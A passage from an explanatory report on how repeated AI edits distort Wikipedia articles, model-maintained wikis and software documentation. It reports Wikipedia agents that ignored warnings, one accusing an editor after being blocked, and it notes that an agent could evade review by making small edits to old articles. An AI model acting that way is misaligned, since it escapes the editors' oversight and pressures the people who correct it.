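Translation tools are another source. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a study of how language editions frame the same topics, checked 889 articles for signs that a bot or Wikipedia's translation tool had produced them. It flagged 13.3 percent of the articles overall and 41.5 percent of those in Swahili. These figures are rough, because bot detection relied mainly on usernames ending in "bot", and they don't measure quality. Leaving out the flagged articles barely changed the study's measure of how differently the editions treat religion.

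Small editions may still be more vulnerable to distortion, because they have fewer people to check translations. One Korean editor estimated that their edition had about 10 percent as many articles as the English one but only 2.5 percent as many active contributors. Models may also translate worse into languages with less training text, which is how Mohamed and colleagues explained the rapid loss of facts in their Thai chains. Brooks and colleagues warn that editors may translate AI-written articles from other languages. Errors in those articles can then reach editions where even fewer people can check the original sources.

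### Following one article through several AI edits

No study appears to have followed the same Wikipedia articles through successive AI edits and checked each version against an approved baseline. The evidence of errors on Wikipedia comes almost entirely from new articles, single translations and single rewrites, so it shows that AI text can introduce errors but not that they build up over repeated edits.

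Song and colleagues matched 1,767 existing articles that received a WikiVault edit with similar articles that did not. In the following week, the WikiVault articles were 8.2 percentage points more likely to receive another edit and 5.4 points more likely to have text removed. Both differences had largely disappeared by the fourth week. In the week they were created, new articles made with WikiVault were 13.6 points more likely to have text removed than comparable new articles.

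Some of this activity may have corrected errors, but the researchers counted edits and removals without judging whether they made the articles more accurate. Existing articles were also 56 points more likely to lose text in the week of the WikiVault edit itself, so the translation may often have replaced what Korean editors had written.

Wikipedia's revision histories contain most of the data needed for a proper test of cumulative distortion. Researchers could choose articles with several tagged AI edits and use the last version before the first AI edit as a baseline, after checking it against its sources. For every later version, they could record whether each baseline claim was still there, kept its hedges and conditions, and still matched its cited source. Changes based on a new source would count as updates rather than distortion. Similar articles edited only by people would show how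 much drift happens without AI.

Finding enough suitable articles would be harder. Of the 9,566 tagged WikiVault edits to Korean articles, 7,607 created a new article and at least 1,767 were the first such edit to an existing one, which leaves fewer than 200 repeat edits. On English Wikipedia, researchers would have to identify many of the AI edits with detectors, which work badly on small revisions. The sample might also miss the worst articles, because an article's history disappears from public view when administrators delete it.

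There are already signs that people are using AI text as the starting point for further edits. Wiki Education found that Pangram had flagged some students' drafts because the students had copied an AI-written section from an existing article to improve it. Perhaps nobody had checked that text before the students began revising it.

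## What do Wikipedia's rules on AI allow, and how are they enforced?

Until March 2026, English Wikipedia's guideline on language models covered only new articles. It didn't forbid editors from having a model repeatedly rewrite an existing article, though they still had to follow the general rules on sources and neutrality.

### From failed proposals to a ban

Editors began discussing chatbot text in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. According to Wikipedia's timeline of these discussions, one suggestion in March 2023 was to tag edits that contain model-written text, but editors considered this impractical with the technology of the time. In October 2023, they voted overwhelmingly against a draft policy.

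A failed proposal for a Wikipedia policy on large language models would have allowed model output if editors checked it by hand, including its references, and disclosed which model they had used. These disclosures would have given researchers the records they now lack for tracing AI edits through an article's history. The proposal would not have limited how often models could revise an article.

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted their first strong rule on AI, criterion G15, which lets an administrator immediately delete a machine-written page that nobody seems to have reviewed. Deletion normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives examples of the evidence required, such as a leftover "Here is your Wikipedia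 article on", or beetle research cited in a computer science article.

G15 does little to prevent drift. It removes whole pages with blatant faults, but a model revising an old article can drop a "may" without introducing a blatant fault.

On 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025), Wikipedia editors promoted a one-point rule to a guideline. It told editors not to use large language models to generate new articles "from scratch". According to Quartz, an attempt to turn it into a broader policy then failed. On 20 March 2026, editors voted 44 to 2 to accept a replacement from Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup.

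### What the March guideline permits

Under the March version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". The rule is relevant to cumulative distortion because "rewrite" covers changes to existing text. The guideline lists two exceptions and, like other guidelines, allows for occasional others.

Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and use some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content. The guideline's original term for these changes was "refinements", but a week after the vote, the text quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) had the narrower "basic copyedits".

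Wikipedia's information page on large language models explains the rules but isn't itself a rule. It describes copyediting as allowing corrections to spelling, punctuation, capitalisation and simple formatting, along with small, uncontroversial changes of style, such as cutting redundant words or splitting a very long sentence. Anything that needs fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting.

In the sensor specification example from the first section, this test would rule out the instruction "make the style more direct" and probably "shorten the section", two of the four instructions used. But "remove repetition" might pass, and that edit did harm only after a later one moved the sentence away from its heading. A permitted copyedit by a model can therefore combine with a later edit made without one to distort the meaning.

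Editors may use a model only on their own writing, and this limit probably matters more than the list of permitted changes. Most established articles have many authors, so no editor is allowed to run the full text through a model. Editors reviewing a model's suggestions also know whether they used a word like "may" deliberately, whereas someone revising another person's paragraph often doesn't know. But an author is allowed to use a model on the same passage repeatedly, and the guideline doesn't tell them to compare the result with their first version.

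Translation is the other exception, and it gives the model a much larger role than copyediting does, because the model writes every sentence of the new text. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM translation requires an editor skilled enough in both languages to confirm that the translation is accurate. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the editor should also check the sources of the original article.

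Without that source check, an error in the foreign article would carry over, as it could with WikiVault. The English rule doesn't cover later translations of the English text into other editions, so a claim could pass through several models with different checks at each step.

Editors may also use models for tasks that don't put model-written text into an article, such as finding contradictions between sections. An editor who acts on a model's bad advice can still introduce an error, but must write the change themselves.

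### From suspicion to removal

Editors often first suspect AI use because of a text's style. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of an IEEE Spectrum interview with Lebleu, describes how the signs have changed. In 2023, editors looked for phrases like "stands as a testament" and for sections headed as conclusions. By 2025, they were relying on subtler habits, such as constantly listing things in threes, which are significant only when several occur together. An editor's speed can also reveal AI use, since nobody can write five articles of several thousand words in five minutes.

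Software now flags some possible AI use. A filter has looked for possible AI text since December 2025 and for possible AI-sourced citations since September 2026. Another tool warns people who paste text from a chatbot, and English Wikipedia has enabled it by default since 24 September. It recognises metadata that chatbots attach to copied text, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*. The developers expected it to miss some cases because this metadata keeps changing. In one test before the release, text pasted from a phone's clipboard didn't trigger it. The developers asked testers to paste at least a full paragraph, so it's unclear how well the tool catches a single reworded sentence.

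The next step is to look at the contributor's other edits and open the citations. At the September panel organised by Wiki Education, the art historian Oliver Wunsch said that all the text a detector had flagged in his courses had failed verification in some way. One unsupported claim would be enough for a text to fail.

When the detector flags text that a course participant has added to an article, Wiki Education's staff remove it. The participant must then quote the source passage behind every claim, and the text can return if the passages support all the claims. According to the information page, Wikipedia's volunteers can act without identifying a specific error once they are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote the text. The burden of proof falls on whoever added the text or wants to restore it.

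If editors dispute a text's origin, they can discuss the case on a noticeboard. They can then revert the edit, move a new article to draft space, or nominate the article for ordinary deletion. G15 is also available, but according to the information page, its conditions seldom apply.

For people who have added AI text many times, there is a faster procedure. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors revert a series of someone's contributions without reviewing each one. It applies if that person

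- has a block for AI use, with enough time to appeal (usually about a week),
- is inactive, meaning no more than five article edits in the last 30 days,
- has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or
- is the subject of a noticeboard discussion that ended in favour of removal.

The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that editors consider very likely to be AI-generated. If the person is the only significant contributor to an article, editors can tag the whole article for deletion. After five days, an uninvolved administrator checks whether the conditions are met. Anyone may restore the material, but only after checking all of it against its sources.

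This is the closest Wikipedia comes to a remedy for accumulated AI edits, but it groups edits by person, and drift builds up within an article. If ten people each have a model reword the same article once, no one editor's history will show a pattern. Reverting also becomes harder once other editors have changed the passage, because whoever reverts it must either discard the later work or separate it from the AI text by hand.

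### Why a detector score isn't enough

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a detector will rarely be wrong about any one edit that a person wrote. Over many edits, the risk adds up. Suppose someone has written 200 substantial contributions without a model, and the detector makes independent errors. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87 percent

An investigator would usually find at least one flagged edit in a prolific editor's history. Errors probably aren't independent, since people whose style resembles a model's would be falsely flagged more often than others. The March guideline allows for this by requiring more than stylistic or linguistic signs before anyone faces sanctions.

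A low score doesn't clear a reworded paragraph either, because detectors often miss revisions.

### The TomWikiAssist account

In early March 2026, before the stricter guideline, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes it as an agent built with Claude. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent said its new articles included "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight".

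Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and raised the matter on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent and posted a statement taking responsibility for the accuracy of its edits. Editors still blocked it, and it later lost access to its talk page after using it to accuse one of them of misconduct.

The Wikipedian thought the Long Bets article was a competent summary and that the agent had caused more drama than damage. The case shows that the existing rules were enough to stop an agent once people noticed it, but it doesn't show that the agent's articles were inaccurate. It also raised a question of accountability, because even if a program promises to verify its sources, editors don't know which person will answer for its mistakes.

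New articles go through a review queue, so an agent that creates them risks being noticed. An agent that made occasional small changes to old articles would avoid that queue. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had been editing a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It was also blocked.

### Rules in other editions and wikis

Each language edition makes its own rules. Contributors to the German edition voted 208 to 108 to ban creating or editing text with language models, in a ballot that ended on 15 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, the ban applies to discussion pages as well as articles, and administrators can permanently block repeat offenders. They should do so only when the evidence is very clear.

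Some opponents argued that such a far-reaching decision needed a two-thirds majority. The proposal received 65.8 percent of the vote, so three opponents would have had to switch sides for it to reach that threshold.

| Edition | New text from a model | Changes to wording | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Barred in articles | Basic copyedits to one's own writing | From another edition, by someone skilled in both languages |
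| German | Barred in articles and discussions | Spelling and grammar | From another edition, after a full check |
| Ukrainian | Barred in articles | Proofreading of one's own text | By someone who knows both languages, after a careful check |
| Korean, using WikiVault | Short drafts based on search results | Not a main function | The main use, with a daily limit |

The German rule is stricter about wording. Editors on German Wikipedia aren't allowed to accept a model's suggestion to split a sentence, which English Wikipedia permits. The German rule also bars recognisably AI-generated texts as sources. heise's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* predicted disputes over this, because many reputable journals now let researchers use models when writing papers.

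The Ukrainian edition adopted its guideline in May 2026, and InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) describes rules very similar to the English ones.

Korean editors, by contrast, allowed WikiVault at first and limited it only after reviewers had fallen behind. Song and colleagues think this worked partly because the community regarded the tool as legitimate and could see where people had used it. Every WikiVault edit carries a tag that lets reviewers find the text again, which a ban on undisclosed chatbot use can't guarantee, although the tag doesn't make the translation accurate.

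Other wikis may choose even looser rules. A draft policy for OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, would accept AI-generated contributions as long as a person oversees them and takes responsibility for their accuracy. The draft appears in the forum thread *Can we ban AI for creating Wiki pages?*

### The dispute over the ban

The main argument for the English ban is about volunteers' time. A chatbot can produce an article in seconds, but checking whether each citation supports its sentence can take hours. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, Lebleu said that administrators were receiving more and more reports about language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". A ban relieves reviewers of some of this work because they no longer have to prove that each paragraph is wrong.

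Supporters also object to the quality of AI-generated text. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that newer models invent less, but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). This argument will weaken if models learn to match claims to sources reliably, but that wouldn't settle the question for some editors. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes one editor, Barkeep49, who wants readers to understand the advantages of an encyclopedia written by people. Another, David Lovett, would have preferred a stricter rule.

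Opponents in the German debate replied that the quality of an article should count, not how someone produced it. It's hard to see how removing an article helps readers if an editor has verified every sentence. But other editors can't see that verification, so they have to repeat it or trust the person. Sage Ross of Wiki Education said at the September panel that fluent AI text has made such trust harder, because coherent writing used to be a sign that a contributor knew the subject.

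The ban also takes help away from weaker writers. One participant in the Phabricator discussion said that much of the AI use on English Wikipedia comes from people who aren't fluent or confident in English. They are still allowed to use a model to correct their grammar, but not to turn rough notes into paragraphs. But people who struggle to write a passage may also struggle to notice that a model has changed its meaning. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), an interview study with editors, found a similar problem among newcomers, who hadn't yet developed the judgement to check model output against Wikipedia's standards.

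Enforcement can also harm editors who are falsely accused. In the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written, and a painful attempt to get the accusation corrected. This is one person's account, and nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. Giving accused editors the burden of proof saves reviewers' time, but it makes each mistaken accusation harder on the person accused.

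Without reliable detection, a ban is largely unenforceable against small revisions, but it can still change what people choose to do. Most contributors who paste in chatbot text aren't trying to deceive anyone, and a clear prohibition is easier to follow than advice to use models carefully.

### Measured effects since March 2026

No one appears to have published a measurement of how the ban has affected English Wikipedia's accuracy or the amount of AI text on it. The closest evidence is the fall in flagged text among Wiki Education's students, but that fall began in autumn 2025, so the March guideline can't have started it. Those students also received automatic emails when the detector flagged their work, and most Wikipedia editors don't get such emails.

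Even a before-and-after comparison of all new articles would be hard to interpret. If the ban led people to disguise AI text better, the flagged share would fall while the real share stayed the same. Checking a random sample of recent edits, human or AI, against their sources would avoid this problem. It would also show whether the articles had become more accurate, which a count of AI text can't do.

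## What happens to wikis that models write and maintain?

English Wikipedia keeps models out of most article writing, but some newer wikis leave both writing and revising to them. Many private ones follow a design by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, described in *LLM Wiki* (2026).

### Karpathy's design

Most assistants that answer questions from a user's files search the files afresh for every question and keep nothing afterwards. In Karpathy's design, the model writes what it finds into linked pages and updates them as new material arrives. The wiki has three layers:

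- The sources are articles, papers and data that the user has collected. The model reads them but never changes them.
- The pages are text files that the model creates and revises. People read them but rarely write them.
- A rules file tells the model how to lay out pages and which steps to follow. Coding agents use similar instruction files.

The user can ask for three operations. To *ingest* a new source, the model reads it, writes a summary page, and revises perhaps 10 to 15 other pages that the source affects. To answer a *query*, the model uses the wiki's pages, and the user can have it save a good answer as a new page. To *lint* the wiki (a programmers' word for automatic checking), the model periodically searches for contradictions, outdated claims, missing links, and pages that nothing links to.

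If a model revises 12 pages for each of 100 sources, it makes 1,200 revisions. That averages four per page in a 300-page wiki, but the page on a central topic might change with almost every source.

The unchanged sources are a safeguard only if someone rereads them. In Karpathy's ingest steps, the model reads the new source and the existing pages, but it doesn't have to reopen the older sources behind those pages. Older claims can then pass from version to version much as they do in a transmission chain. One commenter on Karpathy's page asked how to keep repeated rewriting from removing nuance or gradually turning a hallucination into accepted fact.

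### Wrong pages that agree

An essay about the design, *The Wiki That Thinks*, explains how an error can spread, using a hypothetical wiki page that wrongly recommends the function SHA-256 for protecting passwords. SHA-256 turns any text into a fixed-length code so quickly that an attacker can test billions of guesses per second, which makes it a bad choice for this purpose.

The model next updates the page on authentication, links it to the SHA-256 page, and repeats the recommendation. Later it writes a page on account security based on the authentication page. Eventually four pages recommend SHA-256 and cite one another. When the user runs lint, the model finds no contradiction because the pages agree. The essay calls this "false coherence".

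If an editor corrected only the first page, it would contradict the three pages that still had the error. A model that resolved the contradiction by going with the version on most pages would put the error back.

A new source that states the opposite could expose the mistake. Another commenter on Karpathy's page describes a wiki that compares each new source with the pages it affects and, if they seriously conflict, pauses the update until a person decides which is right. But this check helps only if such a source arrives. The commenter also acknowledges that two old pages could contradict each other for a long time if no check ever covers both.

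The essay supports its argument with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If page Y comes from source X, and page Z comes only from page Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one text reveals about another. A detail of the source that is missing from Y can't be recovered by processing Y further. The theorem doesn't show that the pages must get worse, though, since the two sides can be equal. Models also bring in knowledge from training. A current model would probably recognise the SHA-256 mistake, but it would have no such knowledge of the pressure limit on a company's own pump.

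### A store that an agent writes to itself

The password example is hypothetical. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler version of the same loop. Their store begins with ten short records about one fact, some of them false. At each step, a program picks eight records at random, a model uses them to answer a question, and the program adds the answer to the store as a new record. After 150 steps, the store holds 160 records. In most runs, nobody supplies correct information along the way.

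Let f be the share of records that are false, n the number of records, and k the number the model reads each time. The copy function γ(φ) is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a share φ of the records it reads are false. Averaging this over random selections gives γ_eff(f), the overall rate of false answers. The average change in f at each step is then about

(γ_eff(f) − f) / n

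The share of false records in the store grows if the model's new answers are false more often than the existing records are, and shrinks if they are false less often. For example, if 10 percent of the records are false but only 5 percent of the new answers are, the store will tend to improve.

The threshold between the two cases is easiest to see when f is small. A selection of k records then contains one false record with probability of about k × f, and hardly ever contains two. If the model never goes wrong when all the records are true, it gives a false answer with probability of about k × f × γ(1/k). This is greater than f when

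γ(1/k) > 1/k

With k = 8, an error tends to spread if a model repeats it more than 12.5 percent of the time when one of the eight records it sees is false. This threshold is low because every answer draws on eight records, which gives each false record many chances to be copied.

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, with one in ten records false at the start. The threshold correctly predicted whether the share of false records would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. This result is less impressive if nearly all the runs went in the same direction, because a rule that always predicted that direction would also do well.

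The averages were a poor guide when nine of the ten starting records were false. For four of the five models in the main experiment, which used invented facts, the equation pointed towards a cleaner store. Yet of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records and only 39 with clearly fewer than half. The other 8 were in between. Two runs with the model Gemma 3 27B show how quickly the outcomes separated:

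| Records in the store | False share, first run | False share, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 11 | 82% | 91% |
| 14 | 71% | 93% |
| 31 | 32% | 97% |
| 160 | 7% | 99% |

In both runs, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. It answered correctly in the first run and wrongly in the second, and later answers in each run mostly stayed that way. The runs used different invented facts, so the different results may not be due to chance alone.

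Early corrections helped most. The researchers added 15 true records to stores that started mostly false. When they added all 15 at the beginning, the store still ended mostly false in 20 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent when they spread the records out, 40 percent when they added them at the end, and 47 percent when they added none. One true record changes a small store more than a large one, lowering the false share from 90 to 82 percent in a store of ten records but only from 90 to 89 percent in a store of a hundred.

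They also tried accepting new records only if these agreed with the majority. When most of a store's records were true at the start, this rule helped or made no difference. When most were false, the rule rejected corrections, which pushed the false share to 99 percent for every model. This is the closest experimental evidence that agreement between pages can protect an error, which is the danger in the SHA-256 example.

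Knowing the facts protected the models only partly. When all eight records gave the same wrong capital, the models repeated it 71 percent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent of the time for those they knew best. Most of the models were small, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store.

The exact numbers don't carry over to wikis, because a wiki page contains many claims and the model reads pages it searches for, not a random selection. When Chen and colleagues replaced random selection with a search by meaning, the share of runs in which the store went from 10 percent false to mostly false fell from 53 to 3 percent. But their store is safer than a wiki in another way, because it never deletes anything and a true record can always turn up again. A model that overwrites a wiki page may remove the only correct statement. Nobody has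 measured how often stores in actual use behave like this.

### Repairing the pages

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a working wiki of this kind that Ming, Li and colleagues built at the Chinese company Tencent. Its repair system is called the Error Book. After each batch of sources, programs and a model check the new pages for errors. The Error Book records the probable cause of each error, turns it into a rule, such as never linking to a page that isn't in the index, and gives the model that rule for later batches. The system later rechecks the affected pages and closes the entry if the error is gone. Ordinary code repairs broken links, and a model periodically corrects factual errors.

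In four wikis built from different collections, links to missing pages made up 29 to 64 percent of the errors found, and badly formed source references made up 19 to 29 percent. Claims that the cited source didn't support accounted for 6 to 13 percent, and contradictions between pages for 2 to 7 percent. These are shares of detected errors, and factual errors are harder to detect than broken links. The search for contradictions covers only a sample of pages and would miss pages that agree with each other but are wrong. The system also counts a claim as unsupported if it goes beyond a digest of the source, even though it keeps the full originals, so a page that repeats a mistake in the digest can pass.

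Ming and colleagues tested whether the repairs mattered by switching off the Error Book and using the wikis to answer questions. Scores on three sets of questions fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points out of 100. The test doesn't separate the effect of repairing facts from that of repairing links. Most of the detected errors involved links and references, so repairing those may account for much of the Error Book's benefit.

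On the same three sets, where most questions require facts from several passages, the wikis beat the best of the other search methods by 2.0 to 8.1 points. In a separate test on the works of five Chinese writers, the wiki was again best at questions that drew on several texts. But when the answer was in a single text, the best method that searched the originals scored 2.3 points higher than the wiki. Ming and colleagues think this is because the wiki's summaries sometimes leave out fine details.

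A follow-up, *WikiLoop* (Ming, Li and Que, 2026), trained a model to edit the wiki by rewarding edits that improved later answers to the questions they should help with and penalizing edits that made answers to unrelated questions worse. The penalty could discourage a model from deleting a useful exception while adding something new. But each edit in training was checked against only two unrelated questions, so the model could still remove anything those questions didn't cover without being penalized. The training program also discarded each edit after scoring it, so the scores don't measure what happens when edits accumulate.

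### Deleting a wrong lesson

Agents that learn from experience often write down general lessons from earlier attempts at a task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, explain why removing a wrong lesson may not remove its influence. Suppose a shopping agent concludes from one purchase that the cheapest item is always the right one. It follows this rule for a month, recording each purchase, until its owner notices the rule and deletes it. The next time the agent looks for lessons in its records, it finds a month of cheap purchases and may infer the same rule again, which the researchers call error reproduction.

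Wang and colleagues tested different kinds of memory over ten rounds, using three models and three sets of simulated tasks (household chores, online shopping and science experiments). In seven of the nine combinations of model and task set, agents that stored only the records of their attempts did better than agents that stored only the lessons. In a third method, the agent works out fresh guidance from its records for each task, then discards it. This beat stored lessons in all nine combinations, by 5 to 19 percentage points. But the third method also lets the agent choose between several ways of using its records, so discarding the guidance may not explain the whole improvement.

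The evidence for error reproduction itself is weaker. The researchers found that flawed earlier lessons were associated with flawed later ones, as expected if errors were being reproduced, but this doesn't prove that the earlier flaws caused the later ones.

The same thing could happen in a wiki. If someone deletes a wrong page, the pages and saved answers that the model based on it remain, and the model may use them to write the page again. Karpathy's source layer is safer than an agent's records in this respect, because the model didn't produce it. Some systems also record where each lesson came from. For example, *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) links every rule in a shared document to the attempts that led to it, so that a model can look at the evidence before changing the rule.

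### Two perfect scores that fell on audit

*Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes several projects at the University of Notre Dame that used a template based on Karpathy's design. By convention, people and agents using the template add to or amend pages but don't delete them. In one project, two researchers were developing a program that reads companies' websites and answers a fixed list of questions. Their wiki recorded two experiments, on different manufacturers, in which the program answered all 20 questions.

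During a later test, one of the researchers noticed an answer that gave "prior knowledge" as its source instead of the website. This led to an audit of the earlier experiments, whose detailed answers were still in the wiki. The program had been counting replies such as "not visible on this page" as successful answers. Without those replies, the scores were 14 and 12. After the researcher fixed the program and ran both experiments again, it scored 18 in each. The fix also stopped the program from giving up on a website too early, so the new scores aren't just a corrected count of the old answers.

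Both scores were wrong from the day they entered the wiki, so this was not drift. The case is still relevant because nobody could have done the recount if a model had condensed each experiment to its score and the project had discarded the rest. But the two false perfect scores also stayed in the wiki, with no warning, until someone happened to notice something odd in another experiment.

Saboia Moreira and Sweet consider the record of failures the design's main benefit, because published papers and code usually leave out attempts that didn't work. Another wiki in their study still has a page with a confident rejection of one approach and a note pointing to the later experiments that contradicted it. They developed the template themselves and didn't compare it with ordinary shared documents, so the cases don't show that a model-written wiki preserves failures better than a well-kept project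 diary.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk released Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by the AI model Grok, on 27 October 2025. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared a nearly complete copy of it with English Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were much longer, but much of their content closely followed Wikipedia's. The articles also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars and Stormfront. Articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed from Wikipedia's versions more than other articles did.

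Grok rewrote only some of the articles it took from Wikipedia. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), articles with more references were more likely to be rewritten, and so were articles that Wikipedia's editors had often changed or reverted. The number of references was the strongest predictor. The rewriting was therefore concentrated in articles with many links between claims and sources to preserve, and in articles whose wording editors had argued over most.

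*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) also compares the November 2025 and September 2026 versions of 69 Grokipedia articles. Overall, their length changed little, and citations per thousand words went from 22.3 to 21.9. But the mix of sources changed, and some articles changed a lot. The one on Lionel Messi went from 427 citations to 193, and the one on Roger Federer from 438 to 217.

By September, some Grokipedia articles also cited Grokipedia. In a larger sample of 1,000 articles, 29 did so, including those on Iran and Israel, with 269 such citations in total. The 69 articles had contained none the previous November, but the practice may already have existed. If 2.9 percent of all articles had cited Grokipedia then, a random sample of 69 would have had a 13 percent chance of including none of them. A reader who follows such a citation finds more text by the same model and may mistake it for independent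 support.

None of these comparisons shows whether Grokipedia has become more or less accurate since its launch. Removing half of an article's citations could improve it if those citations were poor.

### Neglect or distortion

Karpathy's main argument for letting a model do the work is that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit. A model can take over the tedious work of updating cross-references, and it can change 15 pages at once. The argument is strong where the realistic alternative is an outdated wiki or none.

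In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes a wiki that Claude built from the archive of Newton's newsletter. Newton had previously kept notes on long-running stories by hand, but updating them became too much work. A script now adds selected news stories to the wiki every morning, and after about a month it had more than 1,440 pages. Newton found it most useful for following a complicated security incident in which new details emerged every few days. Before writing or speaking about the incident, Newton opened the original sources in case the wiki page contained hallucinations.

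But Newton reports that the wiki still needs more or less constant maintenance, because pages grow too long and have to be condensed, and errors in the code stop parts of it from running. Newton also disliked Claude's compressed style and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite much of the system to sound more like a news agency. Condensing and restyling are the kinds of edit that removed the threshold and the hedge from the sensor specification. Newton doesn't report any such losses, but finding them would require comparing the pages with earlier versions or with the sources.

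Readers can often tell that people have neglected a page from its old date and perhaps a few dead links, so they know to be careful. A page that a model revised this morning looks current, even if the model hasn't reopened the source of an older claim for months. The risk is small for a journalist who checks the original sources before publishing, but much larger for a technician who takes a pressure limit straight from the page.

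Karpathy's design has a remedy that an ordinary wiki lacks. Because the sources stay unchanged, an owner who no longer trusts the pages can delete them all and have a model write new ones from the sources. This would remove the accumulated distortion, but also any corrections that people had made only in the pages, and the new drafts would have errors of their own.

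## Does software documentation become less accurate when models maintain it?

Like Karpathy's wiki, software documentation has a source outside the text. A model can compare a manual's description of a command with the code that runs it. But pages also become outdated as the code changes, so model-maintained documentation should be compared with documentation that only people maintain, which has never been very accurate.

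### Documentation that people maintain

Programmers explain code in comments, which are notes inside the code file that the computer ignores. *Are your comments outdated?* (2024) summarises several older studies of them. In three open-source systems, 97 percent of changes to comments came in the same revision as a change to the related code. That figure leaves out comments that nobody changed, including any that should have been updated. Other research found that programmers rarely updated existing comments when they altered the code beside them, and that inconsistent changes to a function and its comments often introduced bugs.

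The best baseline for separate documents is Tan, Wagner and Treude's *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022). Their program, DOCER, looks for the names of functions, variables and classes in wikis and READMEs (a project's introductory pages). It counts a name as outdated if the code contained it when someone last updated the page but no longer does. Among the most popular projects on GitHub, 28.9 percent had at least one outdated name, and those names had been outdated for 4.7 years on average. Of the 800 projects whose full history the researchers examined, 82.3 percent had an outdated name at some point.

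These figures could be too low or too high. DOCER can't detect a changed default value if the name is still there. It also raises false alarms. Of 15 Google projects that received reports of outdated names, four responded positively, four rejected the reports and seven didn't reply.

Even one outdated instruction can cause a lot of trouble. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a change at YouTube broke it in February 2023. The developers fixed the fault the next day but didn't publish a new stable release, so users who ran the update command in the README learned that they already had the latest version. Over the next three and a half months, 518 of the 670 problem reports were about that fault.

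### Updating a page after the code changes

Unlike a transmission chain, a maintenance tool can give the model more than the previous version. *DocSync* (2026), a proposed system for updating documentation, describes the task as finding the text D that maximises

P(D | D_old, C_new, ΔC, K)

where D_old is the existing text, C_new is the current code, ΔC is the latest change to the code, and K is related material that the system has retrieved. Because C_new is there at every revision, a model can correct an earlier mistake about the code. But code seldom records why a limit exists or who measured it. If a revision deletes that kind of content, the next one has no better chance of recovering it than a chain would.

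In *READU*, Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026) tested a tool of this kind on 6,000 recent commits (saved sets of changes) from six large projects, including Linux. A model first discards commits that are unlikely to affect the documentation. For the rest, one agent compares the documentation with the project's own files, and another checks outside facts, such as whether a download link works. A model judge then removes weak and duplicate alerts, and a final agent writes a correction, with instructions to change as little as possible. In one case, a Linux page gave the version of the programming language Rust as 1.85.0 in English but still as 1.78.0 in Italian.

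The tool raised 325 alerts. Of these, 244 were real errors that the commit had introduced, and the tool corrected 217 of them. The researchers reported 66 errors to the projects. Maintainers confirmed 44 and had fixed 26 of those by the time of the paper. The other 22 reports went to three projects that hadn't replied. DOCER found none of the errors when the team ran it on the same commits.

Of the 27 unsuccessful repairs, five left out important details, such as qualifiers or parts of a command, and two removed or weakened useful text. That is little damage, especially since the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was chosen partly for its low cost. But Baek and colleagues judged repairs only for the 244 real errors. Without supervision, the repair agent would also act on the 81 false alerts, so about two thirds of all alerts (217 of 325) would lead to a correct repair of a new error. Many of the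 others would do no harm, since 32 of the false alerts were about plausible problems that existed before the commit. Another 14 were about lists or examples that were deliberately incomplete, where a "repair" could make the page worse.

Gao and colleagues built a more cautious tool. It marks the paragraphs of a README that a code change may have made wrong, gives a reason, and leaves the writing to a person. They tested it on 25,511 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The best version flagged half of the pull requests in which developers had updated the README, but only 28 percent of its warnings were right.

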